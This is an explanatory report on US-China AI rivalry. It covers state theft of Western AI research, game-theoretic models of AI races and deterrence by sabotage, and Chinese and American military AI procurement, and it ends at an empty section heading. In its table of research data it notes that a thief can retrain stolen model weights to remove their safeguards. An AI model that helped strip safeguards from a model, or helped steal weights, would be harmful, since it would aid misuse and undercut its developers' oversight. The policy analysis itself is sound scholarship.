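# Great-power competition in AI and the theft of Western research data by China, Russia and Iran

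## The rivals, the research they want, and what counts as theft

The United States and China are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) and to turn it into military and economic strength. Russia and Iran want that strength too but are far behind. Espionage is part of the competition. US officials accuse China, Russia and Iran of taking research from Western companies, laboratories and universities, and American courts have convicted people in some of these cases. There is a lot of public evidence about China, a fair amount about Iranian theft from universities, and very little about Russian theft of AI research.

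Research data here means any unpublished or restricted product of research, such as source code, chip designs, experimental results, datasets, manuscripts and researchers' correspondence. It also includes model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it.

### The competitors and their positions

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a national AI plan in July 2017. The English version, DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), describes AI as "a new focus of international competition". The plan aims for China to keep pace with the advanced countries by 2020, reach a world-leading level in some technologies by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. It links AI to national defence and provides for research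 to flow both ways between the military and civilian sectors. It also acknowledges that China lacked core algorithms, high-end chips, original results in basic theory and enough top researchers in 2017.

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, restricted China's access to advanced computing chips and to the equipment for making its own. BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) gave mainly military reasons. The bureau said China used such chips and supercomputers to develop weapons of mass destruction, speed up military decisions and improve autonomous military systems. Washington has revised the rules several times since.

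The German broadcaster DW reported that Chinese companies, short of the best chips, turned to open models, whose weights anyone may download, and built them on "good enough" technology. Early in 2025 one of these companies, the little-known DeepSeek, wiped $1 trillion off US technology stocks, according to Gul's *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (2026). In July 2025 the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which called for lighter regulation, faster building of data centres and stricter enforcement of export controls. It also told agencies to help AI developers guard their work against hackers and insiders.

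The size of the US lead in AI depends a good deal on how it is measured. According to an index by the research group Epoch AI, every frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. The US government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026. Stanford University's annual AI Index reported a performance gap of only 2.7% that month, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026). Both kinds of estimate can be right, since a small difference in score may take months of work to close.

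In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat leading American models in a test of front-end coding, which means building the visible part of websites and apps. An Axios article on the release was titled *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, British and American government testers reported that Kimi K3 was far behind the best American models at hacking. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models reached step 28.5. The testers also set 41 tasks in attacking browser software. Kimi K3 never achieved the most severe result, the ability to run any code on the target, while the best American models achieved it in 20 tasks on average.

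The autumn rankings look worse for China, partly because the ranking method changed. On 27 October the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) released a new version of its index, with several harder tests and more private questions. The leader's margin over the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, grew from 3 points to 12 (58 against 46). New American releases then widened it further. In mid-November Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. By early December the top score was 65, and Kimi was twelfth with 47, with no Chinese model in the top ten. Those figures come from 祁 (2026), *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"), a commentary by a Chinese AI entrepreneur who thinks the new test may have revealed a gap that didn't show up in older ones. Gul instead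 compares the depth of the two industries, and finds three American companies at the frontier facing dozens of strong Chinese ones.

No Russian or Iranian developer appears near the top of any of these rankings. That gives both states a reason to copy, but having a reason is poor evidence that they have done so.

### The services

China's main civilian intelligence service is the Ministry of State Security (MSS), and the People's Liberation Army (PLA) collects technology independently. Russia's three services are the SVR, which spies abroad, the GRU, which is the military's intelligence arm, and the FSB, the domestic security service, which has its own hackers. Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) is a military force, separate from the regular army, with its own intelligence and hacking units. In the United States, the FBI investigates, the Justice Department prosecutes, and the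 National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC) warns likely targets.

*Safeguarding Academia*, an August 2025 NCSC bulletin for universities, ranks China as by far the most aggressive collector of Western research. In one of its cases, the MSS recruited Ji Chaoqun in China before he left to study in the United States, then had him gather information on American aerospace engineers it might also recruit.

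The bulletin's two Russian cases do not involve stolen AI research. Between 2018 and 2020 a Russian operative posed as a Brazilian graduate student at Johns Hopkins University, and an earlier one had posed as a student at Columbia. According to NCSC, they were there to collect information on classmates, many of whom would go on to government jobs. The Russian example in an April 2026 notice from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), NCSC's parent body, does not involve stolen AI research either. It concerns two men who bought aviation components under false pretences.

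### What there is to take

The kinds of research data differ in what they would do for a thief, and in what the thief would still have to supply.

| Research data | Use to a thief | What the thief still needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model weights | Run the model at once; retrain it to remove its safeguards | Enough advanced chips to run it |
| Training methods (code, settings, records of failed experiments) | Improve the thief's own models and skip dead ends | Engineers who understand the material, and chips for training |
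| Chip and data-centre designs | Make faster processors, or link thousands of them into one machine | Factories able to produce the parts |
| Datasets | Train on costly expert-written examples; learn the answers to private tests | A model to train |
| Unpublished papers | Gain a head start, or file a patent first | Speed, since publication ends the advantage |
| Correspondence | Learn who works on what and who is unhappy; write convincing lures and job offers | A second operation to exploit it |

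Model weights attract the most worry because they cost an enormous amount to produce but are stored in files that a thief can copy. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) named the theft of weights by a foreign actor as one of three emergencies the US government should prepare for, and warned that the government may have much less power to respond once weights have been stolen. Their scenarios were hypothetical, so the paper records what experts feared in 2024 rather than actual thefts.

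In the October rankings, the leading model scored 58 and the best models with freely downloadable weights scored 32, so stealing the leader's weights would add roughly 26 points to what was available for free. A Chinese company that already had a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro would gain only about 12, and the gain would shrink as the stolen model aged. Training methods probably keep their value longer, because a rival can also apply them to its next model.

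NCSC's list of targets also includes more mundane material, such as laboratory procedures, passwords, budget estimates, grant information and practical know-how. Much of this would look harmless to the person asked for it.

### How research leaves

An insider is a person with authorised access who takes information out. NCSC counts insiders among the greatest sources of intellectual property theft in American research. ODNI reports that one engineer at a company that developed US military technology moved thousands of files to his own devices, including details of systems for detecting missile launches, and pleaded guilty in 2025.

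Breaking into a network does not require an insider. The attacker exploits software that the victim has not updated, or tricks a researcher into giving up a password (phishing), often with a message from an address the researcher has reason to trust.

Some states acquire knowledge by recruiting the people who have it. The best-known examples are China's talent programmes, which pay scientists to bring their expertise to Chinese institutions. Joining one is legal in itself, but problems arise when a member hides the contract from an employer or grant agency, or takes material that belongs to someone else. The offers can be tempting. One Chinese recruitment centre offered a materials expert at a US government laboratory $550,000 a year in research funding. NCSC also describes a South Korean consulting firm that sought American chip experts at $300 or more an hour for clients it would not name,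 and that turned out to be a front for the PLA.

Joint research is harder to judge because the partners are supposed to share their work. A professor may legitimately publish with a foreign laboratory but also take undisclosed foreign money for work that an American agency is funding, or host a visiting student who belongs to a military college and has not said so.

The newest method, distillation, requires no access to a laboratory. A developer puts a large number of questions to a rival's model and trains its own model on the answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had accused Moonshot AI of doing this to Anthropic.

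Real operations mix these routes. ODNI describes a professor from Harbin Engineering University who also lectured at an American university. He set up a US business, won over insiders at a technology company and created a joint venture to transfer restricted technology to China. In 2020, a court found him guilty of conspiring to steal trade secrets.

### Two offences

The main American law against such theft is the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, which protects trade secrets. A trade secret is information that has economic value because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The act therefore does not cover published papers or openly released model weights.

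Section 1832 of the federal criminal code covers theft of trade secrets. Prosecutors must show that the defendant knowingly took the secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, and intended or knew that this would hurt the owner. The beneficiary can be anyone else, including the defendant's own start-up. The secret must also relate to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce.

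Section 1831 covers economic espionage. Under the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* (2021), the defendant must intend the theft to help a foreign state, its agent or a "foreign instrumentality", or know that it will. An instrumentality is a body that a foreign government substantially owns or controls, which can include a university or a company. Unauthorised copying or downloading counts as theft, even if the owner keeps the original. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and neighbouring states, publishes model jury instructions. Its *23.14 Economic Espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831)* lists the foreign benefit first among the elements that prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt.

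To prove that element, prosecutors have to show what the defendant meant or knew. They do not have to show that a foreign government asked for the secret or received it. Intent or knowledge is hard to prove when the files went to a private company, so applications to state talent programmes can become important evidence. The maximum prison term is fifteen years under section 1831 and ten under section 1832. Prosecutors can bring both charges over the same files, as they did against the former Google engineer Linwei Ding.

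Intelligence agencies are concerned with a broader group of people than the statute covers. ODNI warns of "non-traditional collectors", people who have no direct relationship with a foreign intelligence service but acquire technology that supports a foreign government's goals, and says they may do so unwittingly. Someone who helps a foreign state unwittingly cannot be guilty under section 1831, so a count of "collectors" would be very different from a count of spies.

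### Grades of proof

Claims about stolen research rest on anything from a jury's verdict to an unnamed official's remark.

A conviction is the strongest public proof, because prosecutors have proved every element of the charge or the defendant has admitted it, but it proves only that charge. A jury convicted the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber in 2021 of lying about his ties to a Chinese talent programme and failing to report income. NCSC's bulletin lists him beside cases of theft, but the jury did not find that he had passed on any secret. A section 1832 conviction likewise does not establish whether a foreign state was involved. A conviction can also understate what happened, since a defendant who accepts a plea bargain may admit to only part of it.

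An indictment is a formal accusation, made after a grand jury has heard the prosecutors' evidence, normally without the defence, and found probable cause. It can contain detailed names, dates and methods, all of which may be true, but nobody has tested them at trial. If the accused live in Iran or China, a trial may never happen. For example, nine Iranians were indicted in March 2018 over break-ins at hundreds of universities, but the indictment alone does not prove that they did it.

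Technical attribution is a judgement about who carried out a break-in. Investigators compare the malicious code, servers, attackers' working hours and choice of victims with those of earlier attacks, and say how confident they are. They can link two break-ins to the same group more reliably than they can link that group to a particular ministry. Even when an attribution is sound, investigators may not be able to tell what the intruders took, because that requires records the victim may not have kept.

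Official warnings draw on secret intelligence, so they may be the only public trace of real cases, but outsiders cannot check them. The agencies that issue them also have an interest in being heeded. Some warnings fail to separate theft from lawful use. NCSC's bulletin cites a Chinese advance in nuclear reactors as an example of the harm done when adversaries obtain American research, but it attributes the advance largely to *publicly available* US research, and its source is a Daily Mail article. Kratsios's charge against Moonshot AI belongs in the same grade of evidence, because it comes from a named official and no court has tested it.

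An anonymous account, usually a press report that quotes unnamed employees or officials, is the weakest of the five. Readers cannot weigh the speaker's motives or access, and two newspapers with the same story may have spoken to the same person. Such an account may be the first sign of something true, and investigators can use it as a lead, but it cannot by itself establish that a theft took place.

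## Formal models of an AI race and what spying does to it

Verdicts, indictments and warnings are evidence of what people did, while a formal model shows what would happen if states behaved in certain simplified ways. Its results are only as reliable as those simplifications. Researchers have built several models of a race for a dangerous technology, and they disagree about whether spying makes the race more dangerous.

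### The security dilemma

A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to protect itself make another state less safe. The other state responds in kind, and both can end up worse off although neither wanted a conflict. No higher authority enforces states' promises, so a government tends to plan for what a rival could do, whatever it says it intends.

AI is prone to this because the same chips and models serve civilian and military purposes. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) maps the competition as a diagram of causes and effects. A state that sees a rival's AI power growing can enlarge its own supply of chips, electricity, water and skilled workers, or try to damage the rival's. The rival has the same options, so each move gives the other side a reason to make the next. The diagram contains no numbers, so it gives no estimate of how fast this would happen.

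Spying can worsen the dilemma or ease it. A spy may only learn how far a rival has got, or may take research that helps the spy's own side catch up. The victim of a break-in often can't tell which the intruder wanted. The two have very different effects in the models, because theft changes the gap between the rivals rather than just what a state believes about it.

### Racing to the Precipice

Much of the later work builds on a model that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In the model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

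A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The model draws each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is high, skill usually decides the race and cutting corners gains little. The teams then settle into a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team could gain by departing alone. Armstrong and colleagues solved for it under three information conditions:

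- no information, where teams don't even know their own capability;
- private information, where each team knows only its own;
- public information, where every team knows everyone's.

For two teams with e = 1 and µ = 2, the paper's formulas put the chance of disaster at zero with no information, 33% with private information and 42% with public information. Under private information, only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team wins only if its rival is also weak. Under public information, a strong team also takes risks whenever it sees a rival close behind, and close races are more common than races between two weak teams.

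Private information can be more dangerous than public information. With e = 0.5 and µ = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78% when information is private and 67% when it is public. The chance is still lowest, at 50%, when no one has any information.

### Two teams that know everything

In the public-information case with two teams, suppose the leader chooses safety s. The laggard starts behind by the capability gap, so to win, it must cut its own safety to just below s − gap, which gives it an expected payoff of about s − gap. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − e) × s, since the leader's AI works with probability s and is worth 1 − e to the laggard.

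The laggard therefore gains from overtaking only if s − gap > (1 − e) × s, or s > gap ÷ e. If the leader chose more safety than gap ÷ e, the laggard would choose less safety and overtake it. If the leader chose less, it would take extra risk in a race it was already winning. Safety can't exceed 1, so the leader chooses gap ÷ e or 1, whichever is smaller. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result.

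The model does not include theft, but it is easy to add. Suppose the laggard steals enough research to halve a gap of 0.3, and both sides know it.

| Capability gap | Chance of disaster, e = 1 | Chance of disaster, e = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 (before the theft) | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 0.15 (after the theft) | 0.85 | 0.7 |

The less hostile pair is safer in both rows, but the theft costs it more, because it had more safety to lose.

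The effect of other thefts depends on the gap they leave. If it is still at least e, the leader keeps full precautions and nothing changes. A theft that brings the two sides exactly level makes disaster certain. One that puts the thief 0.3 ahead returns the risk to its original level, with the two sides' positions reversed.

The risk of disaster can also depend on whether the victim notices the theft. With e = 0.5, a victim that still believes the gap is 0.3 sets its safety at 0.6, and the thief can win with safety just under 0.45. The victim then loses the race, but the chance of disaster is about 0.55, lower than the 0.7 that follows a theft both sides know about. At e = 1, the risk is 0.85 whether or not the victim notices.

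These results depend on strong assumptions. Each unit of safety a team gives up adds exactly one unit of speed, only the winner's precautions matter, and the teams choose once, with no chance to bargain. Most importantly, the team with the highest score always wins, however small the margin. A team close behind can then win everything by taking slightly more risk, which is why narrowing the gap is so dangerous under these assumptions.

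Real competition may not have a single prize. An article in Lawfare, a US publication on national security law, argues that weapons technology has always spread quickly to other states able to build it, that AI will spread faster because digital technology is easy to copy, and that the contest will have no finish line. If that is right, a state loses little by coming second, and e could be low even between bitter rivals.

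### When knowing more makes a race safer

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of this set-up but added luck. The better-placed state is more likely, but not certain, to win, and a parameter called decisiveness, m, sets how much more likely. A lead of 0.3 in the final score wins about 57% of the time when m is 1 and about 86% when m is 6. In the limit of infinite m, the higher score always wins and the leader's safety is gap ÷ e, as before.

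When the model includes luck, states that discover they are nearly level take fewer precautions, while states that discover they are far apart compete less. In the high-enmity case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plotted, public information is more dangerous than private information when m is above about 6, and safer when m is below that. They count a world where espionage makes secrets impossible to keep as one with public information. So spying that only reveals a rival's progress would tend to reduce the risk early in the race, when nobody knows which approach will work, and raise it near the end.

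The researchers' historical example of harmful ignorance is the missile race of the late 1950s. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built fast in response. In 1961 Washington learned that it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4, but by 1965 it had more than 1,000. The launch of Sputnik in 1957 is their opposite example, because the Americans learned that they were narrowly behind and sped up. The researchers chose one race to fit each combination of gap and information, so these cases illustrate the model but don't test it.

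Emery-Xu and colleagues left theft for future work, noting only that spying probably saved the Soviet atomic bomb programme a year or two. In one extension of their model, the loser's tests can also cause a disaster. Both sides then take fewer precautions, because each bears the whole burden of its own caution but gets only part of the benefit. The theft of an AI model could create that situation, since the thief and the owner can both run it.

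Under other assumptions, narrowing the gap has different effects. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, a moderately hostile laggard doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader, so a theft that let it catch up could lead it to use the technology. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of that work, a larger gap between very hostile rivals brings more risk, so a theft that narrowed the gap could make the race safer. Whether theft raises or lowers the risk depends on how hostile Washington and Beijing are to each other and how much AI research still depends on luck, and nobody has measured either.

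### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that rivals who can see each other's work may not race to build superintelligence, which is AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They reason that any great power would sabotage a rival's project rather than let that rival gain the power to dominate everyone else. It would act covertly at first, then with open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, with strikes on data centres. A state that expects this has little reason to start such a project. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, although nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, while MAIM threatens action before a rival achieves superintelligence.

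As precedents for the sabotage, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and Allied sabotage of Germany's in the Second World War. It adds that MAIM would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and reliably disrupt it.

Critics doubt that states could observe their rivals' AI progress well enough for deterrence to work. Jason Ross Arnold points out in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that chips and data centres are visible but better algorithms are not. This is partly why DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. A state could lose everything by missing a breakthrough, or start a needless conflict by mistaking a cloud-computing project for a superintelligence project. Arnold also warns that spying to monitor a rival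 is hard to distinguish from stealing to overtake it. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* likewise lists the difficulty of observing thresholds as one of the main limits of the nuclear analogy.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, doubts that the sabotage would work. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that developers could restore a damaged model from a saved copy, and that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the ones it could have. Delay is a weak threat against a state that expects to win permanent dominance. MIRI also finds the plan circular, because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to win inspections, but without inspections they may not know when to sabotage.

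Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They say a vague threshold can still deter, as it does for cyberattacks on the American power grid, and they name one activity that would clearly justify sabotage, which is using a huge fleet of AIs to design the next generation with no human involvement. They expect it would take months or years to get from there to superintelligence, long enough for rivals to act. They also argue that MAIM would be useful even if a determined state raced anyway, because it would slow that state down and expose its intentions. This is a good answer to the charge that MAIM is worthless, but in making it they concede that the threat might not prevent the race.

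MAIM is also hard to reconcile with protecting research from theft, because much of the security that keeps thieves out of a laboratory also keeps out monitors and saboteurs. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against hardening AI projects so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, the only threat left would be a missile strike.

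Researchers at RAND, a US policy institute, have proposed relying less on threats. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, favours mutual restraint and resilience over threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, attribute the race to a belief that whoever first builds artificial general intelligence (AGI) will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They propose making the United States resilient enough to withstand a rival's success, so that it would have less to fear from coming second.

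### The Manhattan Trap

In November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI first. A month later, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argued in *The Manhattan Trap* that such a race would defeat its own purpose. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. They argue that these same assumptions make racing extremely dangerous. A rival would see the project as a threat to its existence, the developers would be rushing to build something stronger than any army before they knew how to control it, and whoever did control it could overpower their own country's democracy.

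Theft affects the first of these dangers. If rivals can steal the research, they can easily keep pace and the lead disappears. If they can't, they may attack instead. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly argue that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if they lost hope of sabotaging their rivals or stealing their best models. On this view, perfect security in American laboratories could also be dangerous.

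Katzke and Futerman describe the choice as a trust dilemma. In their illustration, both states get 10 if they hold back and 1 if they race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each state therefore wants to hold back if it expects the other to, and to race if it expects the other to race. With these payoffs, holding back has the higher expected payoff if a state thinks its rival has more than a one-in-nine chance of holding back too.

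That low threshold depends on invented payoffs. If racing alone were worth 9, a state would need to be more than 50% confident that its rival would not race. If it were worth more than 10, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is better whatever the other side does. A RAND newsletter described a study that found the contest for AGI could take that form. The risk of theft lowers the payoff from racing alone, because a lead that others can steal is worth less to the state that wins it.

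Hendrycks and Khoja reply that wary states would not accept a voluntary halt without some way to detect and stop cheating. Katzke and Futerman also want verification, but think it could be enough even if far from perfect, because both sides would gain so much from a halt. A superintelligence project would need enormous data centres, which satellites can see. They concede that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would make cheating easier to hide. An inspection thorough enough to prove compliance may also reveal secrets worth stealing. According to research that Katzke and Futerman cite, this trade-off is why arms control treaties are rare. They expect it to be milder for superintelligence than for AI in general, because a superintelligence project would be easier to tell apart from civilian work.

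### Export controls and the incentive to steal

American export controls on advanced chips are meant to widen the gap, or at least maintain it. A wider gap makes the race safer in the two-team model, but the controls also make it more expensive to catch up honestly, which may make theft more attractive.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes AI development in two steps. A developer spends money on computing operations, then uses training methods to turn those operations into performance. Export controls affect the first step, because a Chinese company gets less computing for its money. If controls cut its computing to a quarter, it would need methods four times as efficient to reach the same performance. In image recognition, better methods halved the computing needed roughly every nine months between 2012 and 2022, so a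 fourfold improvement took about eighteen months. A company that copied a competitor's methods could save much of that time.

Those methods have also become harder to get legally. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. According to Pilz and colleagues, such methods now spread mainly through leaks, independent rediscovery and employees who change companies.

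Stolen model weights would save a company even more work, but a company short of chips can run fewer copies of the model. Chip controls therefore probably do more to raise the value of stolen training methods, which help a company get more out of the chips it has. Companies can also respond legally, such as by developing efficient methods themselves or building on open models. Chinese collection of American technology began years before the chip rules of October 2022, so the rules can only have added to an existing motive.

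## Strategies, purchases and war records: how rivalry shapes military AI

In the race models, a state that sees a rival close behind speeds up and takes fewer precautions. It is harder to tell whether real armed forces do this. Officials who want money for a weapon nearly always cite a rival, so a strategy paper that cites one is weak evidence that the rival was the reason for the weapon. Purchasing notices are better evidence of what a force wants, and wartime records show what it uses, but neither usually records the reason.

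### What the strategies promise

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, signed an AI strategy for the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The strategy describes military AI as "a race for the foreseeable future" in which "speed wins" (Department of War, 2026). Hegseth told commanders that moving too slowly was a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". Alignment means how reliably an AI model does what its developers and users intend, so he was asking commanders to tolerate some misbehaviour to get models sooner.

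Under his deadlines, the department must be able to field new commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and anyone who refuses a data request from the Pentagon's AI office must justify the refusal within seven days. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by statute. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a funding review.

In the memo, Hegseth wrote of "adversaries" and "the enemy" without ever mentioning China, and claimed that the United States was already ahead of them. That makes the memo hard to explain with a race model, because in the two-team model a leader with a wide enough lead keeps full precautions. But the lead may have been less secure than he suggested. About two weeks earlier, the Pentagon had told Congress that Chinese language models narrowed the gap with American ones during 2024 (DefenseScoop, 2025).

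The Pentagon's 2023 strategy had a different tone. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, said when she presented it that "unsafe systems are ineffective systems", according to an account from Joint Base San Antonio. Washington had already restricted chip exports to China on military grounds by then, so the existence of a rival can't explain the change in tone. In between, a new administration took over, Chinese models got closer to American ones, and AI became much more useful to soldiers. The documents alone don't show which of these developments caused the change.

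Some programmes are openly aimed at a rival. In August 2023 Hicks announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, and said it was meant to overcome China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and people. The Pentagon missed the target. Hicks also stressed safety that year, so an official can take the rivalry seriously without concluding that precautions are optional.

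Chinese planners describe the PLA's modernisation as a move from mechanisation (modern equipment), through informatisation (networks and data), to "intelligentisation", the use of AI and other new technologies to decide faster and strike more precisely. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, connect this to two ideas about how to win. "System destruction warfare" means paralysing an enemy by hitting the communications, sensors and command systems its forces depend on. "Multi-domain precision warfare" uses AI to help find those weak points.

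The United States is the obvious opponent for such a doctrine because its forces rely so heavily on satellites and data links. McFaul and Bresnick write in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that Chinese political and military leaders believe AI could help the PLA catch up with the US military, or even overtake it. However, some of the standard English-language account of Chinese doctrine comes from reports by the Pentagon, which is hardly neutral.

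Russian and Iranian leaders have made grand, vague statements about AI that are not much of a guide to what their armed forces have bought. Vladimir Putin told Russian students in September 2017 that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, said in 2021 that Iran should be among the ten leading countries in the field.

### American programmes

Maven is the oldest of the large American programmes. The Pentagon started it in 2017 so that software could search the drone video that its analysts had no time to watch, at first for the campaign against Islamic State. From the beginning, its founders also wrote of staying ahead of capable competitors. It has grown into the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system that runs on software from the American company Palantir. The system combines information from many sources and helps officers choose what to strike.

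Hegseth's strategy added seven "pace-setting projects", each with one leader and a first demonstration due within six months. GenAI.mil is meant to give three million military and civilian staff access to leading American models at every classification level. Agent Network covers AI agents for battle management, from planning a campaign to carrying out a "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to hitting it. Open Arsenal is supposed to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years".

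Of the three, Open Arsenal is the most closely connected with rivalry, because technical intelligence is largely information about other countries' weapons. GenAI.mil is the least connected, because a chatbot would be just as useful to a staff officer drafting a budget if there were no military competition with China.

### What the PLA asks companies to build

Probasco and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They used keyword searches and a language model to pick these out of a larger set of purchasing documents, and a language model to translate them. They then read a large subset themselves and checked the translations against the original Chinese.

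Many of the requests fit the view that China is building tools to counter American strengths. PLA units wanted to detect US ships and submarines and to counter American satellites. One unit wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once across more than 200 miles. Another wanted to test encryption methods, including one the Japanese government used until 2013. The researchers therefore suspect that the PLA hopes to read old intercepted messages as well as new ones.

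Other requests have no obvious connection with the United States. Units asked for software to forecast social unrest and natural disasters, to recognise people by their faces or the way they walk, and to monitor phones for visits to gambling, loan and adult websites, which might expose the phone's owner to blackmail. The PLA is interested in decision-support systems partly because its leaders don't trust their own officers' judgement.

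The study has serious limits, most of which Probasco and colleagues acknowledge. It leaves out classified purchases, and the researchers found no requests for major weapons. They did not count requests by purpose, so their statement that the PLA emphasises American strengths depends on their reading of the documents. Outsiders can't easily check that reading, because the requests are no longer online and the study does not cite them individually. Most of the budgets were small and the deadlines were often three to six months, which looks like experimentation. The requests also don't show whether the resulting systems worked.

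Contract awards are closer to actual spending. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* covers 2,857 AI-related awards from the same two years, which went to 1,560 organisations. Only 338 of these, just over one in five, won more than once, which also suggests a buyer trying out many suppliers. But eleven of the fifteen biggest winners were state-owned companies or defence research bodies, so the older defence industry still dominates at the top.

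Some hardware has moved beyond trials, or has at least been shown in public. At a parade in September 2025, China displayed unmanned ground vehicles, air and sea drones, and autonomous combat aircraft meant to fly beside piloted jets, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*.

Chinese forces have also repeatedly requested civilian language models, most often DeepSeek's. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counted dozens of PLA documents requesting tools based on these models over about six months of 2025. In November 2026, two US House committees published more examples, which IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarised. The table combines cases from the committees and from McFaul and Bresnick.

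| Date of notice | What the PLA wanted | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2024 | Zhipu's GLM models on a military office network | IANS |
| March 2025 | A cyber training range that works with DeepSeek and supports "intelligent attack" | McFaul and Bresnick |
| May 2025 | Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips for electromagnetic and infrared modelling with DeepSeek and Qwen | McFaul and Bresnick |
| August 2025 | A DeepSeek system for translation, flight-path analysis and comparing images | McFaul and Bresnick |
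| January 2026 | Servers for a command system using Qwen and DeepSeek | IANS |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax models that work without the internet, for writing software and building agents | IANS |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek or Qwen to help write medical records and assist doctors | IANS |

The phrase "intelligent attack" appears again in a July 2026 notice for a cyber range. The PLA may have been expanding the idea or still looking for someone to build it. The committees identified no live operation in which the PLA used DeepSeek. They reported, with "moderate confidence", a channel between a PLA cyber unit and Zhipu, because people associated with the unit had visited the company's Beijing headquarters several times. They did not say what the visitors discussed.

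The committees' chairmen urged Washington to tighten limits on Chinese models, while McFaul and Bresnick urged it to keep advanced American chips out of China. These aims don't make the notices less genuine, but they probably affected which ones each group publicised. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips for security reasons, and many notices do require Chinese technology. But McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. They could not say how much the PLA received, so the requests show that it is interested in these chips but not that it depends on them.

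### Ukraine and Iran

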